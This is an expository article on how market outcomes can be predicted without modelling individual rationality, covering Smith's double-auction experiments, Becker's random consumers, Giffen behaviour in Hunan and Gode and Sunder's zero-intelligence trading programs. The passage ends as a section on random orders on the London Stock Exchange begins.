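# Predicting Market Outcomes Without Modeling Individual Traders

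## What does it take to predict a market without modeling its traders?

Economists judge a market mostly by the price at which a good sells, how much of it is sold, and who ends up with it. The textbook way to predict these outcomes is to assume that each buyer and seller makes the best choice available, then add up the choices. But real people are often ignorant, inattentive or mistaken, so some economists have looked for a method that assumes less about them. They argue that competition determines much of the outcome regardless of what the traders are thinking. Testing that claim requires a prediction specific enough to be proven wrong, and a very small market is enough to produce one.

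### Supply and demand among fourteen people

Suppose seven people each want one unit of some good and value it at 140, 125, 110, 95, 80, 65 and 50. Seven others each have one unit to sell, at costs of 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60. Economists call these figures reservation prices, meaning the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept. Demand at a given price is the number of buyers willing to pay it, and supply is the number of sellers willing to accept it.

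| Price | Buyers willing | Sellers willing |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 7 | 3 |
| 52 | 6 | 5 |
| 57 | 6 | 6 |
| 62 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 3 | 7 |

At a price of 42, four buyers go without and have reason to offer more, while at 100, four sellers have unsold goods and reason to accept less. At any price between 55 and 60, buyers want six units and sellers offer six. Below 55 the sixth seller drops out, and above 60 the seventh comes in. The price and quantity at which the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer is called the competitive equilibrium. A range of equilibrium prices is not unusual when goods are sold in whole units. Pennanen (2026), in *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*, gives a similar example in which any price from 5 to 6 clears the market.

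The gains from trade are the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, summed over all trades. The price doesn't affect this sum, because the seller receives whatever the buyer pays. If the six buyers with the highest values trade with the six sellers with the lowest costs, the gains are 615 minus 255, or 360, which is the most that any set of trades can achieve. Seven pairs can all trade at a profit if the buyer at 140 trades with the seller at 60, the buyer at 125 with the seller at 55, and so on down to the buyer at 50 with the seller at 30. But the total gains then fall to 350, because the added buyer values the good at 50 and the added seller's cost is 60.

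All of this comes from fourteen numbers, and each trader knows only one of them. The arithmetic does not explain how traders who cannot see the table would find a price between 55 and 60.

### Smith's classroom markets

In 1948, the Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin ran a market experiment with students, letting buyers and sellers circulate and bargain in pairs. Prices were volatile and the traders captured only a fraction of the possible gains, according to Gjerstad and Shachat's *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Chamberlin concluded that the standard model of competition was wrong. His former student Vernon Smith disagreed. According to a recollection quoted in *Fast Convergence in the Double Oral Auction* (2015), Smith decided during a sleepless night that the experiment was a good idea but used the wrong trading arrangement, and that he should borrow the one used on stock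 and commodity exchanges.

That arrangement is the double auction, a market in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. On a modern exchange, a computer displays the best bid and the best ask. If the best ask is 70 and a buyer bids 70 or more, they trade immediately at 70. A lower bid waits, and the next buyer has to beat it. The New York Stock Exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the European Power Exchange all work this way, as Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) note in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*. For that paper, they rebuilt one of Smith's markets with language models as the traders.

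For the experiments in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, Smith (1962) gave each student a card with a reservation price that nobody else saw. He told them never to trade at a loss and to think of the difference between the card and the price as profit, though he paid them nothing in these tests. Anyone could raise a hand and shout a bid or an ask, and anyone on the other side of the market could accept it. The pair then dropped out until the next round, which began with the same cards. Each student knew only their own reservation price and the bids, asks and trades they had heard, so no student knew the supply and demand schedules or could have calculated the equilibrium.

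Smith's first test had eleven buyers and eleven sellers, with cards running from $0.75 to $3.25 on both sides. The predicted outcome was six trades at $2.00. Smith measured dispersion as the standard deviation of prices around the predicted price, not around their own average, and expressed it as a percentage of the predicted price.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
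| Dispersion | 11.8% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Average price | $1.80 | $1.86 | $2.02 | $2.03 | $2.03 |
| Trades | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The students made five trades in each of the first three rounds, one fewer than predicted. The cards allowed prices from $0.75 to $3.25, but the students traded between $1.70 and $2.25. In round four, the average price was good, but the students made one trade too many. A buyer and a seller who would not trade at equilibrium both found partners, and the seventh trade cost the group at least $0.50 of a possible $7.50 in gains.

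Ten small tests are not much evidence, and Smith called any broad generalization premature, but the result has held up since. In *Competitive Market Behavior*, Ikica, Jantschgi and colleagues (2023) ran 104 such markets with more than 1,700 people and found that they converged after a handful of rounds. Early prices were usually below equilibrium, which benefited buyers, as in Smith's first test.

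The explanation came much later than the prediction. Pennanen proved that if traders in repeated double auctions bid exactly what a unit is worth to them, given what they already hold, then any prices and holdings that the process keeps returning to are a competitive equilibrium. This equilibrium may differ from the one an economist would compute before trading starts, because early trades move wealth between people. The proof covers a somewhat different market from Smith's, because Pennanen's traders keep what they buy from one auction to the next, whereas Smith reset the cards each round.

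### Direction, level and survivors

"Predicting a market" can mean at least three things, and they are not equally hard.

The direction in which a market responds to a change is the easiest thing to predict. If every buyer's value rises by 20 in the market of fourteen, the equilibrium price and quantity both increase, from six trades at 55 to 60 to seven trades at 60 to 70. Smith tested this kind of change by handing buyers new cards partway through an experiment. In one test, with a graduate class, the average price rose from $3.12 to $3.68, overshooting the new equilibrium of $3.45, and then fell to $3.52. In another, the price had reached only $3.07, short of the predicted $3.40, when he raised demand, but it still rose at once to $3.52. Someone who knew only that demand had increased would have correctly predicted that the price would rise in both tests.

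The price at which a market settles is harder to predict. In Smith's fourth test, every seller's card showed $3.10, so the price should have ended there, but it stuck at about $3.32. When Smith cut demand, the number of trades moved in the right direction, falling from nine a round to eight, then seven, then six, but the price stayed near $3.30. He suspected that sellers saw no point in a sale that earned them nothing. He later repeated the design with the same schedules but with real money, including, it appears, five cents for each completed trade, and by the third round every trade was at $3.10. The price level therefore depended on a small detail of the traders' motives.

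The remaining prediction is about the traits of the traders who survive. At a price of 57, the seller with a cost of 60 never makes a sale. If staying open costs anything, that seller eventually leaves, and only sellers with costs of 55 or less remain, even if none of them tried to be efficient. Smith ran one pilot of this kind, in which sellers had to pay their costs before trading and could sit out a round. By the last two rounds, the sellers with costs of $5.00, $4.50 and $4.25 were staying out. The seller at $4.25 could have made a profit at the predicted long-run price of $4.50, but prices had been below that in the early rounds, and losses can drive out a firm that would have covered its costs later.

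### Two kinds of efficiency

Economists also use the word "efficient" in two senses to describe how well a market has done. Allocative efficiency is the gains from trade achieved as a share of the largest gains possible. The seven-trade outcome above scores 350 out of 360, or 97%. Informational efficiency means that a price already reflects the available information, so its errors cannot be predicted from that information. The economist Eugene Fama distinguished grades of informational efficiency in 1970. Econlib explains that in the weak form, past prices and other market data do not help predict future returns, and in the semistrong form, no public information does.

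A market can have allocative efficiency without informational efficiency, or the reverse. Suppose the six best-placed pairs in the market of fourteen trade in order, starting with the buyer willing to pay the most and the seller willing to accept the least, and each pair splits the difference. They capture all 360 of the possible gains from trade, so allocative efficiency is perfect. The prices are 85, 80, 75, 70, 65 and 60. If this happens every day, anyone able to resell could easily profit by selling early and buying back late.

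Suppose a company's manager spends $100 million of its cash on a factory worth $60 million. Investors hear of it, and the company's market value drops by $40 million within minutes. The new price is right and nobody can profit by betting against it, but the $40 million is still gone. Dow and Gorton (1997), in *Stock Market Efficiency and Economic Efficiency*, start from the observation that managers decide what to invest, so the prices at which investors trade existing shares do not directly allocate capital. *The Unimportance of Being Efficient*, an article on securities law, goes further and argues that stock prices mainly redistribute wealth among investors, so making them more accurate may do little to improve how resources are allocated.

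### Three ways to do without a theory of the individual

One argument rests on the limits of people's budgets. If a good doubles in price and incomes stay the same, people can no longer afford some of the purchases they used to make, so they tend to buy less of it even if they choose carelessly. This helps predict whether the amount bought will rise or fall, but it is little help in predicting where the price will settle.

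Another explanation for convergence is the rules of trading. Smith's eighth test is direct evidence. He let only the sellers call out prices, expecting prices to stay high. After the first round they averaged $2.12 to $2.20, below the predicted $2.25, because buyers who had overpaid early refused to do it again. When he let the buyers quote too, prices moved back toward equilibrium. According to the Nobel Prize's *Foundations of Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2002), Charles Plott and Smith found in 1978 that prices converged more slowly when traders had to post one price for a whole round. Later researchers took the idea to its extreme by replacing the people with programs that bid at random.

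The contrast with Chamberlin is weaker support than it looks, because Smith made the bids public and also ran several rounds where Chamberlin ran one. Smith wrote that he could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium only through some kind of learning. If he was right, the rules can bring a market to equilibrium only if traders can at least remember earlier prices.

The last argument is based on survival. Firms that lose money for long enough close, whatever their owners intended. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that this alone could make an industry look well planned, even if nobody in it had any foresight. The argument requires that losses do close firms, and that conditions stay stable long enough for the closures to accumulate.

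## Would demand curves slope down if people chose at random?

In the market of fourteen, demand fell as the price rose because no buyer would pay more than a unit was worth to them. The economist Gary Becker argued in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962) that limited budgets would make demand fall even if buyers ignored what goods were worth. The law of demand is the tendency to buy less of a good when its price rises. Economists usually derive it by assuming that each consumer picks the best bundle of goods they can afford. Becker derived it by assuming that consumers choose at random, and separately by assuming that they stick to their habits.

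### Consumers who pick at random

Suppose a consumer has an income of 100 and spends all of it on onions, at 10 a sack, and on other goods, at 1 a unit. They could buy ten sacks and nothing else, or no onions and 100 units of other goods, or any combination in between that costs exactly 100. On a graph, these bundles form a straight line, the budget line. Becker's impulsive consumer picks a point on it at random, with every point equally likely. That amounts to drawing a share between 0 and 1 and spending that share of income on onions. The average share is one half, so:

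average purchase = income ÷ (2 × price)

| | Income | Price of onions | Most the consumer can buy | Average purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Price doubles | 100 | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Price doubles, income rises | 150 | 20 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

A price increase makes onions more expensive relative to other goods and also makes the consumer poorer. To separate the two effects, economists imagine raising the consumer's income by just enough to keep the old bundle affordable, as in the last row. The average consumer used to buy 5 sacks and 50 units of other goods, which cost 150 at the new price. With an income of 150, random consumers could still buy 5 sacks on average, but they buy 3.75, because the bundles with the most onions are now out of reach and the extra income has added bundles with more of other goods.

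Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, showed that any distribution of random spending shares, not just an even one, gives the same kind of demand curve. If people spend 20% of their income on onions on average, the average purchase is 0.2 × income ÷ price. A rational consumer whose tastes led them to spend a fixed 20% on onions would buy the same amount. Peck's proof requires the distribution of shares to stay the same when prices and incomes change, which is a stronger condition than it sounds.

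### What the average hides

The result holds on average, but many individuals do the opposite. When the price doubles and income stays at 100, a quarter of consumers who choose at random buy more onions than before. With the compensating rise in income, three in eight do. *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior* (Peck, 2004) simulated such consumers in a spreadsheet. When the price fell from 2 to 1, average purchases rose from 22.7 to 42.6, but four of the fourteen consumers listed individually bought less.

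The group therefore has to be fairly large. In the compensated example above, ten random consumers would buy more at the higher price about one time in seven, just by chance. Fifty would do so less than one time in a hundred. Peck's group of ten did move in the wrong direction, and his group of fifty moved in the right one. The consumers also have to choose independently, because a thousand people who all copy one neighbor are no more predictable than that neighbor.

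The argument also doesn't correctly predict how much purchases will fall. Random consumers spend the same total on a good whatever its price, so a 10% price increase always cuts their purchases by about 9%, whether the good is onions, salt, insulin or cinema tickets. If a 10% increase in cigarette prices cuts sales by 6%, to use an example of Peck's, random choice predicts the right direction but too large a fall.

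### Consumers who stick to their habits

Becker's other consumers are inert, meaning they buy what they bought last time for as long as they can afford it. Suppose they start out spread evenly along the old budget line, and then the price of onions doubles and their incomes rise to 150. Those who bought five sacks or fewer can still afford their old bundle and keep buying it, but the rest have to cut back. If they keep their onions wherever possible and cut back on other goods, only those who bought more than 7.5 sacks have to buy fewer, and the average falls from 5 sacks to about 4.7. If they cut back only on onions, it falls to about 4.4. The average falls in both cases without anyone comparing prices or thinking about what they want.

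The argument doesn't work for price drops, though. If the price of onions falls and incomes stay the same, everyone can still afford their old bundle, so a completely inert population would keep buying it.

In *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Langlois (2009) suggested a possible real case of budgets changing behavior that people find hard to change deliberately. He cited a study of 2,100 households in the Philippines, which found that buying a mobile phone reduced tobacco consumption by about a third in households with a smoker. The researchers concluded that money for phone calls had come out of the tobacco budget. But they did not assign the phones at random, so the families who bought them may have differed in other ways, as one of Langlois's readers objected.

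Becker's reasoning also applies only to costs that reduce what a person can buy. An article by Marcus Shera on Econlib gives the example of a pedestrian with five dollars who meets a mugger. The pedestrian can hand over the money or keep walking and risk being shot. The threat makes walking on far more dangerous, but it is still an option, so a pedestrian who chose at random would walk on just as often as if the mugger weren't there. To explain why real pedestrians hand over the money, one has to assume that they understand the threat.

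### Who changes the price?

The economist Israel Kirzner replied to Becker within months. He accepted that random or inert consumers would buy less at a higher price, but asked how the price would reach that level.

Suppose a hundred of the random consumers above come to a market where onions cost 10 a sack. They try to buy about 500 sacks, but sellers have only 250. The equilibrium price is 20, since at that price the consumers would try to buy about 250. Nothing in Becker's account moves the price from 10 to 20. A consumer who finds the stall empty has no reason to offer more, because they didn't particularly want onions in the first place. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes Kirzner's view that prices move toward equilibrium because people whose plans have failed make better ones. Someone has to notice the shortage and see that they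 would gain by bidding or charging more.

Becker's account of firms doesn't explain how prices are set either. He supposed that a firm may produce any quantity at which the price covers its average cost. A higher price makes larger quantities viable, so firms that choose at random among the viable quantities will produce more on average. But these firms, like consumers, take the price as given, so neither side of the market sets it.

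Becker published a reply in February 1963, alongside a rejoinder by Kirzner. According to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, Becker did not acknowledge the problem of where prices come from in his reply. They suspect that he tacitly assumed an auctioneer who calls out prices until supply matches demand, a common device in economic theory. Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet, who reprinted the whole exchange in their 2009 edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), side with Kirzner and say that Becker had assumed that people act purposefully without admitting it.

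Kirzner was right that a demand curve is not a theory of prices, but that doesn't mean the missing part has to be human purpose. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer argue that it could be the rules of trading, and they cite Gode and Sunder's later experiments with programs that bid at random.

### Evidence that fits both theories

Economists often defend the assumption of rationality by arguing that a theory may treat agents as if they were maximizers, whatever they really do, because the outcomes match. Becker's result weakens falling demand curves as evidence for this argument, because random choice produces them too. Becker recognized this, writing that households behave "not only 'as if' they were rational but also 'as if' they were irrational" (quoted in Murray, 2024, *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*).

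Becker meant this as a defense of ordinary economics, since its predictions would survive even if its psychology was wrong. Shalizi (2018), in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)*, thinks it undermines ordinary economics instead. If budgets alone explain why demand curves slope down, the assumption of rationality is superfluous. Economists also use that assumption to infer from people's purchases how much they value what they buy, and budgets can't replace it there. A random consumer who hates onions buys as many, on average, as one who loves them. The demand curve has the usual slope, but the onions don't go to the people who value them most, and the gains from trade may be far below the maximum. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer similarly conclude that without rationality, economists can still claim that markets are orderly, but not that they are optimal.

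A researcher has to look at individuals to tell the two theories apart. Economists test for consistency by checking whether someone picks bundle A when B is affordable, and then picks B when A is affordable. No fixed set of preferences could strictly favor each bundle over the other. But this test can be easy to pass. In the onion example without compensation, the two budget lines never cross, so no pair of choices can be inconsistent. With compensation they do cross, but only one random consumer in six makes an inconsistent pair of choices, so the other five would appear rational in a single test.

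Random choice is therefore a useful rival to rational choice as a hypothesis about what consumers buy. Moscati and Tubaro (2009), in *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, examined experiments that compared the two. In their 2011 article, *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, they surveyed six such experiments and concluded that the as-if defense is weak in several senses. They also argued that it had a bad influence on how economists designed the experiments.

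### How the spread of incomes helps

Becker's consumers follow the law of demand on average because their mistakes cancel out. The mathematical economist Werner Hildenbrand derived a similar result for consumers who make no mistakes.

Consistent consumers can break the law of demand, because a price increase also makes them poorer. People buy less of most goods when they are poorer, which reinforces the law. But they buy more of some cheap foods, and if this effect is strong enough, a consistent person will buy more of such a food when its price rises. A market of only rational people can have a demand curve of almost any shape, so rationality alone does not guarantee the law.

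In *On the "Law of Demand"*, Hildenbrand (1983) considered a population whose members make consistent choices, in the sense above, and would all buy the same things if they had the same income. He proved that total demand obeys the law of demand if the number of people at each level of spending falls as spending rises.

The reason is easiest to see with one good. Suppose people with no money buy no rice, people with an income of 100 buy 10 kilos, and people with an income of 200 buy 4. If the price of rice rises slightly, someone who buys *q* kilos loses *q* times the increase. The effect of that loss on their purchases is *q* times the rate at which *q* changes with income, which is half the rate at which *q*² changes with income. If people are spread evenly over incomes from 0 to 200, the poorer half together cut their purchases by an amount proportional to half of 10², or 50, and the richer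 half increase theirs by an amount proportional to half of (10² − 4²), or 42. The increase can never exceed the reduction, because purchases start at zero and *q*² cannot end up below zero. When poor people outnumber rich ones, the lower incomes, where purchases first rise from zero, count for even more.

In reality, there are usually more people with lower-middle incomes than with the very lowest. Marhuenda (1995), in *Distribution of Income and Aggregation of Demand*, extended the result to some distributions with a single peak, but he still assumed that price changes don't affect anyone's income. That assumption fails for a rice farmer, whose income depends on the price of rice. Quah (2000), in *The Monotonicity of Individual and Market Demand*, extended the result differently, by identifying the kinds of preferences for which the law holds.

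*Empirical Evidence on the Law of Demand* (Jerison, Hildenbrand and Hardle, 1991) made the idea testable. It showed that the law holds if income effects, averaged over all households, have the right sign in a precise mathematical sense. Economists can estimate this average from a survey of what households at different incomes buy. The estimate requires an assumption about how households' characteristics are distributed, but no data on how anyone responds to a price change.

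### Rice in Hunan

The best-known exception to the law of demand is named after Robert Giffen. In 1895 the economist Alfred Marshall credited him with observing that poor families buy more bread when its price rises. Suppose someone has 12 yuan and needs ten meals. A rice meal costs 1 yuan and a meat meal costs 2, so they buy eight rice meals and two with meat. If the price of a rice meal rises to 1.20, ten rice meals use up the entire budget, so they give up meat and buy ten rice meals instead of eight. At 1.50 they can afford only eight meals of any kind, so their rice purchases fall again. Giffen behavior therefore requires people who are poor, but not so poor that they already eat only rice.

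For more than a century, economists had no convincing real-world example of Giffen behavior. In *Giffen Behavior and Subsistence Consumption*, Jensen and Miller (2008) looked for one in an experiment with 1,300 poor urban households in China. Half were in Hunan, where people mostly eat rice, and half in Gansu, where they mostly eat wheat. For five months in 2006, randomly chosen households received vouchers worth 0.10, 0.20 or 0.30 yuan off each 500 grams of rice or wheat flour. That much rice cost about 1.20 yuan before the discount. Each household member listed everything they had eaten the previous day, once before the subsidy, once during it and once after it ended.

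Jensen and Miller report the results as elasticities, the percentage changes in consumption for a 1% increase in price. A negative elasticity is consistent with the law of demand, and a positive one indicates Giffen behavior.

| Hunan households | Elasticity of rice consumption |
|---|---|
| All | +0.22 (not statistically significant) |
| Up to 80% of calories from rice | +0.45 |
| 60% to 80% of calories from rice | +0.64 |
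| More than 80% of calories from rice | −0.61 |

The pattern matches the example. The very poorest, who ate little besides rice, bought less of it when its price rose, while those slightly better off bought more. Among households that ate a reasonable amount of meat, a 1% increase in the price of rice cut meat consumption by about 1.1%, which would have freed money for the extra rice.

The evidence from Gansu is weaker. The elasticity there was −0.35 overall and not statistically significant, and it was clearly positive only in narrow subgroups. Jensen and Miller acknowledge that searching through subgroups for a result risks bias. They point out that Gansu households ate almost no meat they could give up, and that they could switch between home-made bread, which the vouchers subsidized, and unsubsidized shop-bought noodles.

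Cheating could also have produced the Hunan result. If families sold their vouchers, the extra cash alone might have led them to eat less rice. The researchers required signatures on the vouchers, handed them out monthly and audited the shops, and they found no sign of resale.

Random choice implies an elasticity of −1, which is far from the estimate for Hunan as a whole. The estimate for the poorest group is closest to −1, probably because people who spend nearly all their money on rice have hardly any choice to make. A larger sample of the same households would not make the prediction more accurate. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but these families all responded to the same problem in the same way. As rice became more expensive, they spent a larger share of their budget on it, whereas Peck's proof requires that share to stay fixed on average.

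This does not mean that the demand curve for rice in China slopes upward. Jensen and Miller do not expect Giffen behavior in a whole market, where better-off buyers and the very poorest both buy less when the price rises. The old textbook example, potatoes in the Irish famine, fails because potatoes became expensive when blight destroyed much of the crop, so the Irish as a whole could not have been eating more of them.

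## How close do random bidders come to the predicted equilibrium?

Becker's random consumers took prices as given, so his account could not explain where prices come from. Thirty years later, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder put random traders into a double auction, where the traders' own bids and asks set the price.

### A trading program one line long

In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder traces the experiment to the stock market crash of 1987, which the press blamed on computer trading. Sunder doubted this and started a course at Carnegie Mellon University in which students traded in a double auction and then wrote programs to trade for them. The students wanted to compete against a program by their teacher, so he and Gode wrote one with a single line of code. Sellers asked a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random price between zero and their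 value. Theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and the price in a market of twelve copies of this program ended up close to that. Sunder and Gode assumed a bug had caused this and spent months looking for it, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) compared people with two kinds of random program, called zero-intelligence traders. Ladley (2012) describes the set-up in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. There were five markets with different supply and demand, each with twelve traders. The human traders were graduate business students. They had four minutes to trade, and the programs had 30 seconds. The programs had no memory and drew whole-number prices from 1 to 200, with every allowed price equally likely. The constrained programs could not bid above their value or ask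 below their cost. The unconstrained ones could, so they often traded at a loss.

*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* reproduces the results for allocative efficiency, the share of possible gains achieved.

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 99.7% | 99.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 90.2% |
| Constrained programs | 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.2% | 97.1% |
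| Unconstrained programs | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.7% | 48.8% | 86.0% |

The constrained programs averaged 98.7% across the five markets, the students 97.6%, and the unconstrained programs 78%. The unconstrained programs scored about 90% in only two markets, although summaries of the experiment, including Ladley's, often give that as their overall score.

### Prices and profits

The programs matched the students less well on price. Unconstrained programs traded at wildly varying prices. With constrained programs, prices started scattered but moved closer to equilibrium as each round went on. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, notes that Gode and Sunder confirmed this trend statistically. But the programs' prices were just as scattered at the start of each new round, whereas the students' prices settled down. In simulations by Gjerstad and Shachat,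 constrained random bidders' prices varied about five times as much as people's.

Gode and Sunder also measured how far each trader's profit was from what the theory predicts:

profit dispersion = √(average of (actual profit − equilibrium profit)²)

A market can be perfectly efficient and still have high profit dispersion. This happens in the market of fourteen when the six best-placed pairs each trade at the midpoint between the buyer's value and the seller's cost. The buyer with a value of 140 makes a profit of 55, compared with 82.50 at an equilibrium price of 57.50, and the seller with a cost of 30 makes 55 instead of 27.50. Profit dispersion for the whole market is about 16, which is large compared with the average profit of 26.

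Ladley reports that profit dispersion was significantly higher among unconstrained programs than among constrained programs or students. It also tended to fall slightly from day to day among the students, but not among the programs, which could not learn from the previous day.

### Why random bidding works

In the market of fourteen, a constrained program with a value of 140 bids 70 on average, while one with a value of 50 bids 25. The first is therefore much more likely to find a seller. If each bids once and the seller with a cost of 30 asks once, the first program's bid is high enough for a trade about one time in four, and the second's only about one time in forty. Low-cost sellers have a similar advantage because they can ask lower prices.

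The double auction strengthens this tendency by giving priority to the highest bid and the lowest ask, so the buyers who value the good most and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first. The gains from each trade tend to shrink as the round goes on.

This order also explains why prices move toward equilibrium. At the start, a trade could happen at any price from 30 to 140. If the three highest-value buyers have traded with the three lowest-cost sellers, the range shrinks to between 45 and 95. After five such trades, the remaining buyers have values of 65 and 50 and the remaining sellers have costs of 55 and 60, so the next price must be between 55 and 65, close to the equilibrium range of 55 to 60. The traders have learned nothing, and the next round starts with a range of 30 to 140 again.

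The order is only approximate, since a low-value buyer sometimes makes a lucky bid early. But while Becker's consumers might spend half their income on onions they disliked, a constrained program assigned a value of 50 for a good never bids more than 50, so its bids contain some information about that value.

### When mistakes are cheap

Random bidders sometimes let the wrong people trade, but in the market of fourteen this barely reduces the total gains. If all seven pairs trade, the gains are 350 out of 360, or 97%, whoever trades with whom. The constrained programs cannot do worse than this if they have enough time. Every buyer except the one at 50 values the good more than any seller's cost, so all six will trade. If the buyer at 50 does not trade, the remaining seller must have a cost of at least 50, and the gains are between 350 and 360.

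Unconstrained programs would do almost as well here. They can keep trading until every unit is sold, which also yields 350. A high score in this market would therefore not be evidence that either the ban on losses or the trading rules matter.

Tubaro gives an example in which poor matches between buyers and sellers can lose most of the possible gains. Five buyers have values of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The best outcome is three trades with total gains of 15. But the buyer at 10 could trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on. Each of the five pairs would gain 1, for a total of 5, or 33% of the maximum. This can happen even if everyone refuses to trade at a loss, and it is unlikely only because the buyer at 10 will usually find a cheaper seller first.

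Gode and Sunder's fourth market is the most informative of the five because bad trades could greatly lower the score there. The unconstrained programs scored 48.8%, while the constrained programs scored 98.2%. In the first two markets, the unconstrained programs already scored 90%, which left much less room for improvement.

### Which trading rules matter?

*What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (Gode and Sunder, 1997) works out how much individual rules contribute to efficiency. A market can lose potential gains when people trade at a loss, when people who could both profit fail to agree, or when someone trades in place of a person who would have gained more. A rule that traders must refuse losses solves the first problem.

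Repeated bidding makes random bidders more likely to trade. Suppose a buyer values a good at 1, a seller's cost is 0, and each quotes a random price between 0 and 1. The bid is higher than the ask half the time, so expected efficiency is 50% if they have only one chance. If they can keep quoting, they will eventually trade.

Preventing the wrong person from trading is harder. Suppose a seller has one unit that costs nothing to produce. One buyer values it at 1, and many others value it at a lower amount, *v*. If the unit goes to whoever bids first, the buyer who values it most has almost no chance of getting it, and efficiency is about *v*, which could be close to zero.

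Now suppose that bids are binding and the highest one wins. In a large crowd, someone will bid close to *v*. The best buyer bids randomly between 0 and 1, so they are outbid with probability *v*. When that happens, the market loses 1 − *v* of the possible gains, so the expected loss is *v* × (1 − *v*).

| Value to the others (*v*) | Chance that the best buyer loses | Gains lost if so | Expected efficiency |
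|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.9 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.1 | 91% |

Buyers who value the good very little rarely win, and buyers who value it almost as much as the best buyer reduce efficiency only slightly when they win. Efficiency suffers most when the other buyers' values are between these extremes, and even then expected efficiency is at least 75%. According to Sunder, letting the seller make offers too raises this minimum to 81%, because a low bid then wins only if the seller also happens to ask a low price.

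Other rules also help. If the market collects bids and asks before matching them, a low-value buyer can't win just by being quick, though the market takes longer to find a price. Publishing the bids and asks lets the best-placed traders outbid others sooner. Ladley describes an experiment by Tim Bollerslev and Ian Domowitz, who varied how many unfilled orders a market kept on its books. When it kept more of them, constrained random traders produced less volatile prices. Although the traders had no memory, the stored orders preserved information about earlier bids and asks.

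### Trading two goods

So far, each unit has had a fixed value to each trader. But what people will pay for bread depends on how much bread and money they already have. In *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004) simulated trading between programs that owned two goods and whose willingness to exchange one for the other changed as they traded. Each program proposed small random trades, but only ones that would leave it better off.

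In all four simulated economies, trading continued until the outcome was Pareto optimal or very close to it. An outcome is Pareto optimal when no further trade could benefit one side without harming the other. This result is not very surprising, because programs that keep proposing improvements and accept nothing else stop only when no improvements are left.

But many outcomes are Pareto optimal, and they divide the gains differently. In 100 runs of each economy, the programs' final holdings clustered near the competitive equilibrium, but not at it. Prices ended up close to the equilibrium price, but earlier trades at other prices had already affected how much each side owned.

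The researchers also had 28 people trade red and green chips. The average price was 0.64 green chips per red chip, compared with a predicted 0.49. One group ended up with 93% of its predicted utility (how well off the chips made its members), and the other with 110%. People therefore missed the predicted division too, although they had only one session and bargained in pairs rather than through a double auction.

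### Price ceilings that should have no effect

Laboratory experiments published in 1981, by Mark Isaac and Charles Plott and by Vernon Smith and Arlington Williams, found that a price ceiling slightly above the equilibrium price pushed prices down. In theory, if a good sells for $10, a law against charging more than $11 should make no difference. Both pairs of researchers suspected that traders had changed their strategy, with sellers reducing their opening asks to comply with the ceiling and buyers responding with lower bids.

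In *Double Auction Dynamics*, Gode and Sunder (2003) repeated Smith and Williams's experiment with constrained random bidders, who have no strategy to change. Without a price ceiling, the average price matched the equilibrium price of 46.5. With a ceiling of 47, it fell to 45.01. Random bidders normally trade both above and below the equilibrium price, and the ceiling rules out most of the higher trades.

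With a ceiling, prices rose during each round, as they had with human traders. Low-cost sellers tend to trade first, so very low prices are possible early in a round but not later. Without a ceiling, high early prices offset the low ones.

Random bidders reproduced five of the seven effects that Gode and Sunder listed from the human experiments, including that prices varied less later in a round, efficiency stayed close to 100%, and profits moved from sellers to buyers. The first two matches are less impressive, because random bidders' prices vary less later in a round even without a price ceiling, and efficiency in this market could not have fallen below 88% even if every unit had been traded.

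The two effects missing from the random-bidder markets require traders who differ in bargaining skill or remember earlier conditions. Among human traders, the side that bargained better before the ceiling continued to do so afterward, but the random bidders were all equally bad at bargaining. When the experimenters removed the ceiling, prices in the human markets temporarily jumped above it, which Gode and Sunder attribute to traders' memory of the old limit.

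People also learn to ignore a ceiling, and introducing one after a human market has settled at equilibrium has no effect. Gode and Sunder conclude that ceilings affect people early on because people adjust their behavior too little, not because they adjust it strategically. This is consistent with an experiment by Timothy Cason and Daniel Friedman, described by Ladley, in which random bidding explained the results well when traders were inexperienced.

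A ceiling can also reduce efficiency more than its effect on price suggests. In another simulation, one buyer valued a good at 1 and another at 0.4. Lowering the ceiling from 1 to 0.4 cut efficiency from about 91% to 55.5%. The market rejected any bid above the ceiling, and most of the rejected bids came from the buyer who valued the good more.

### Random orders on the London Stock Exchange

Researchers cannot calculate the efficiency of a real stock market, because they don't know what each trader thinks a share is worth. In *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets*, Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2003) instead tested whether random orders could explain two measurable quantities, the spread (the gap between the best bid and the best ask) and the price diffusion rate (how quickly prices wander).

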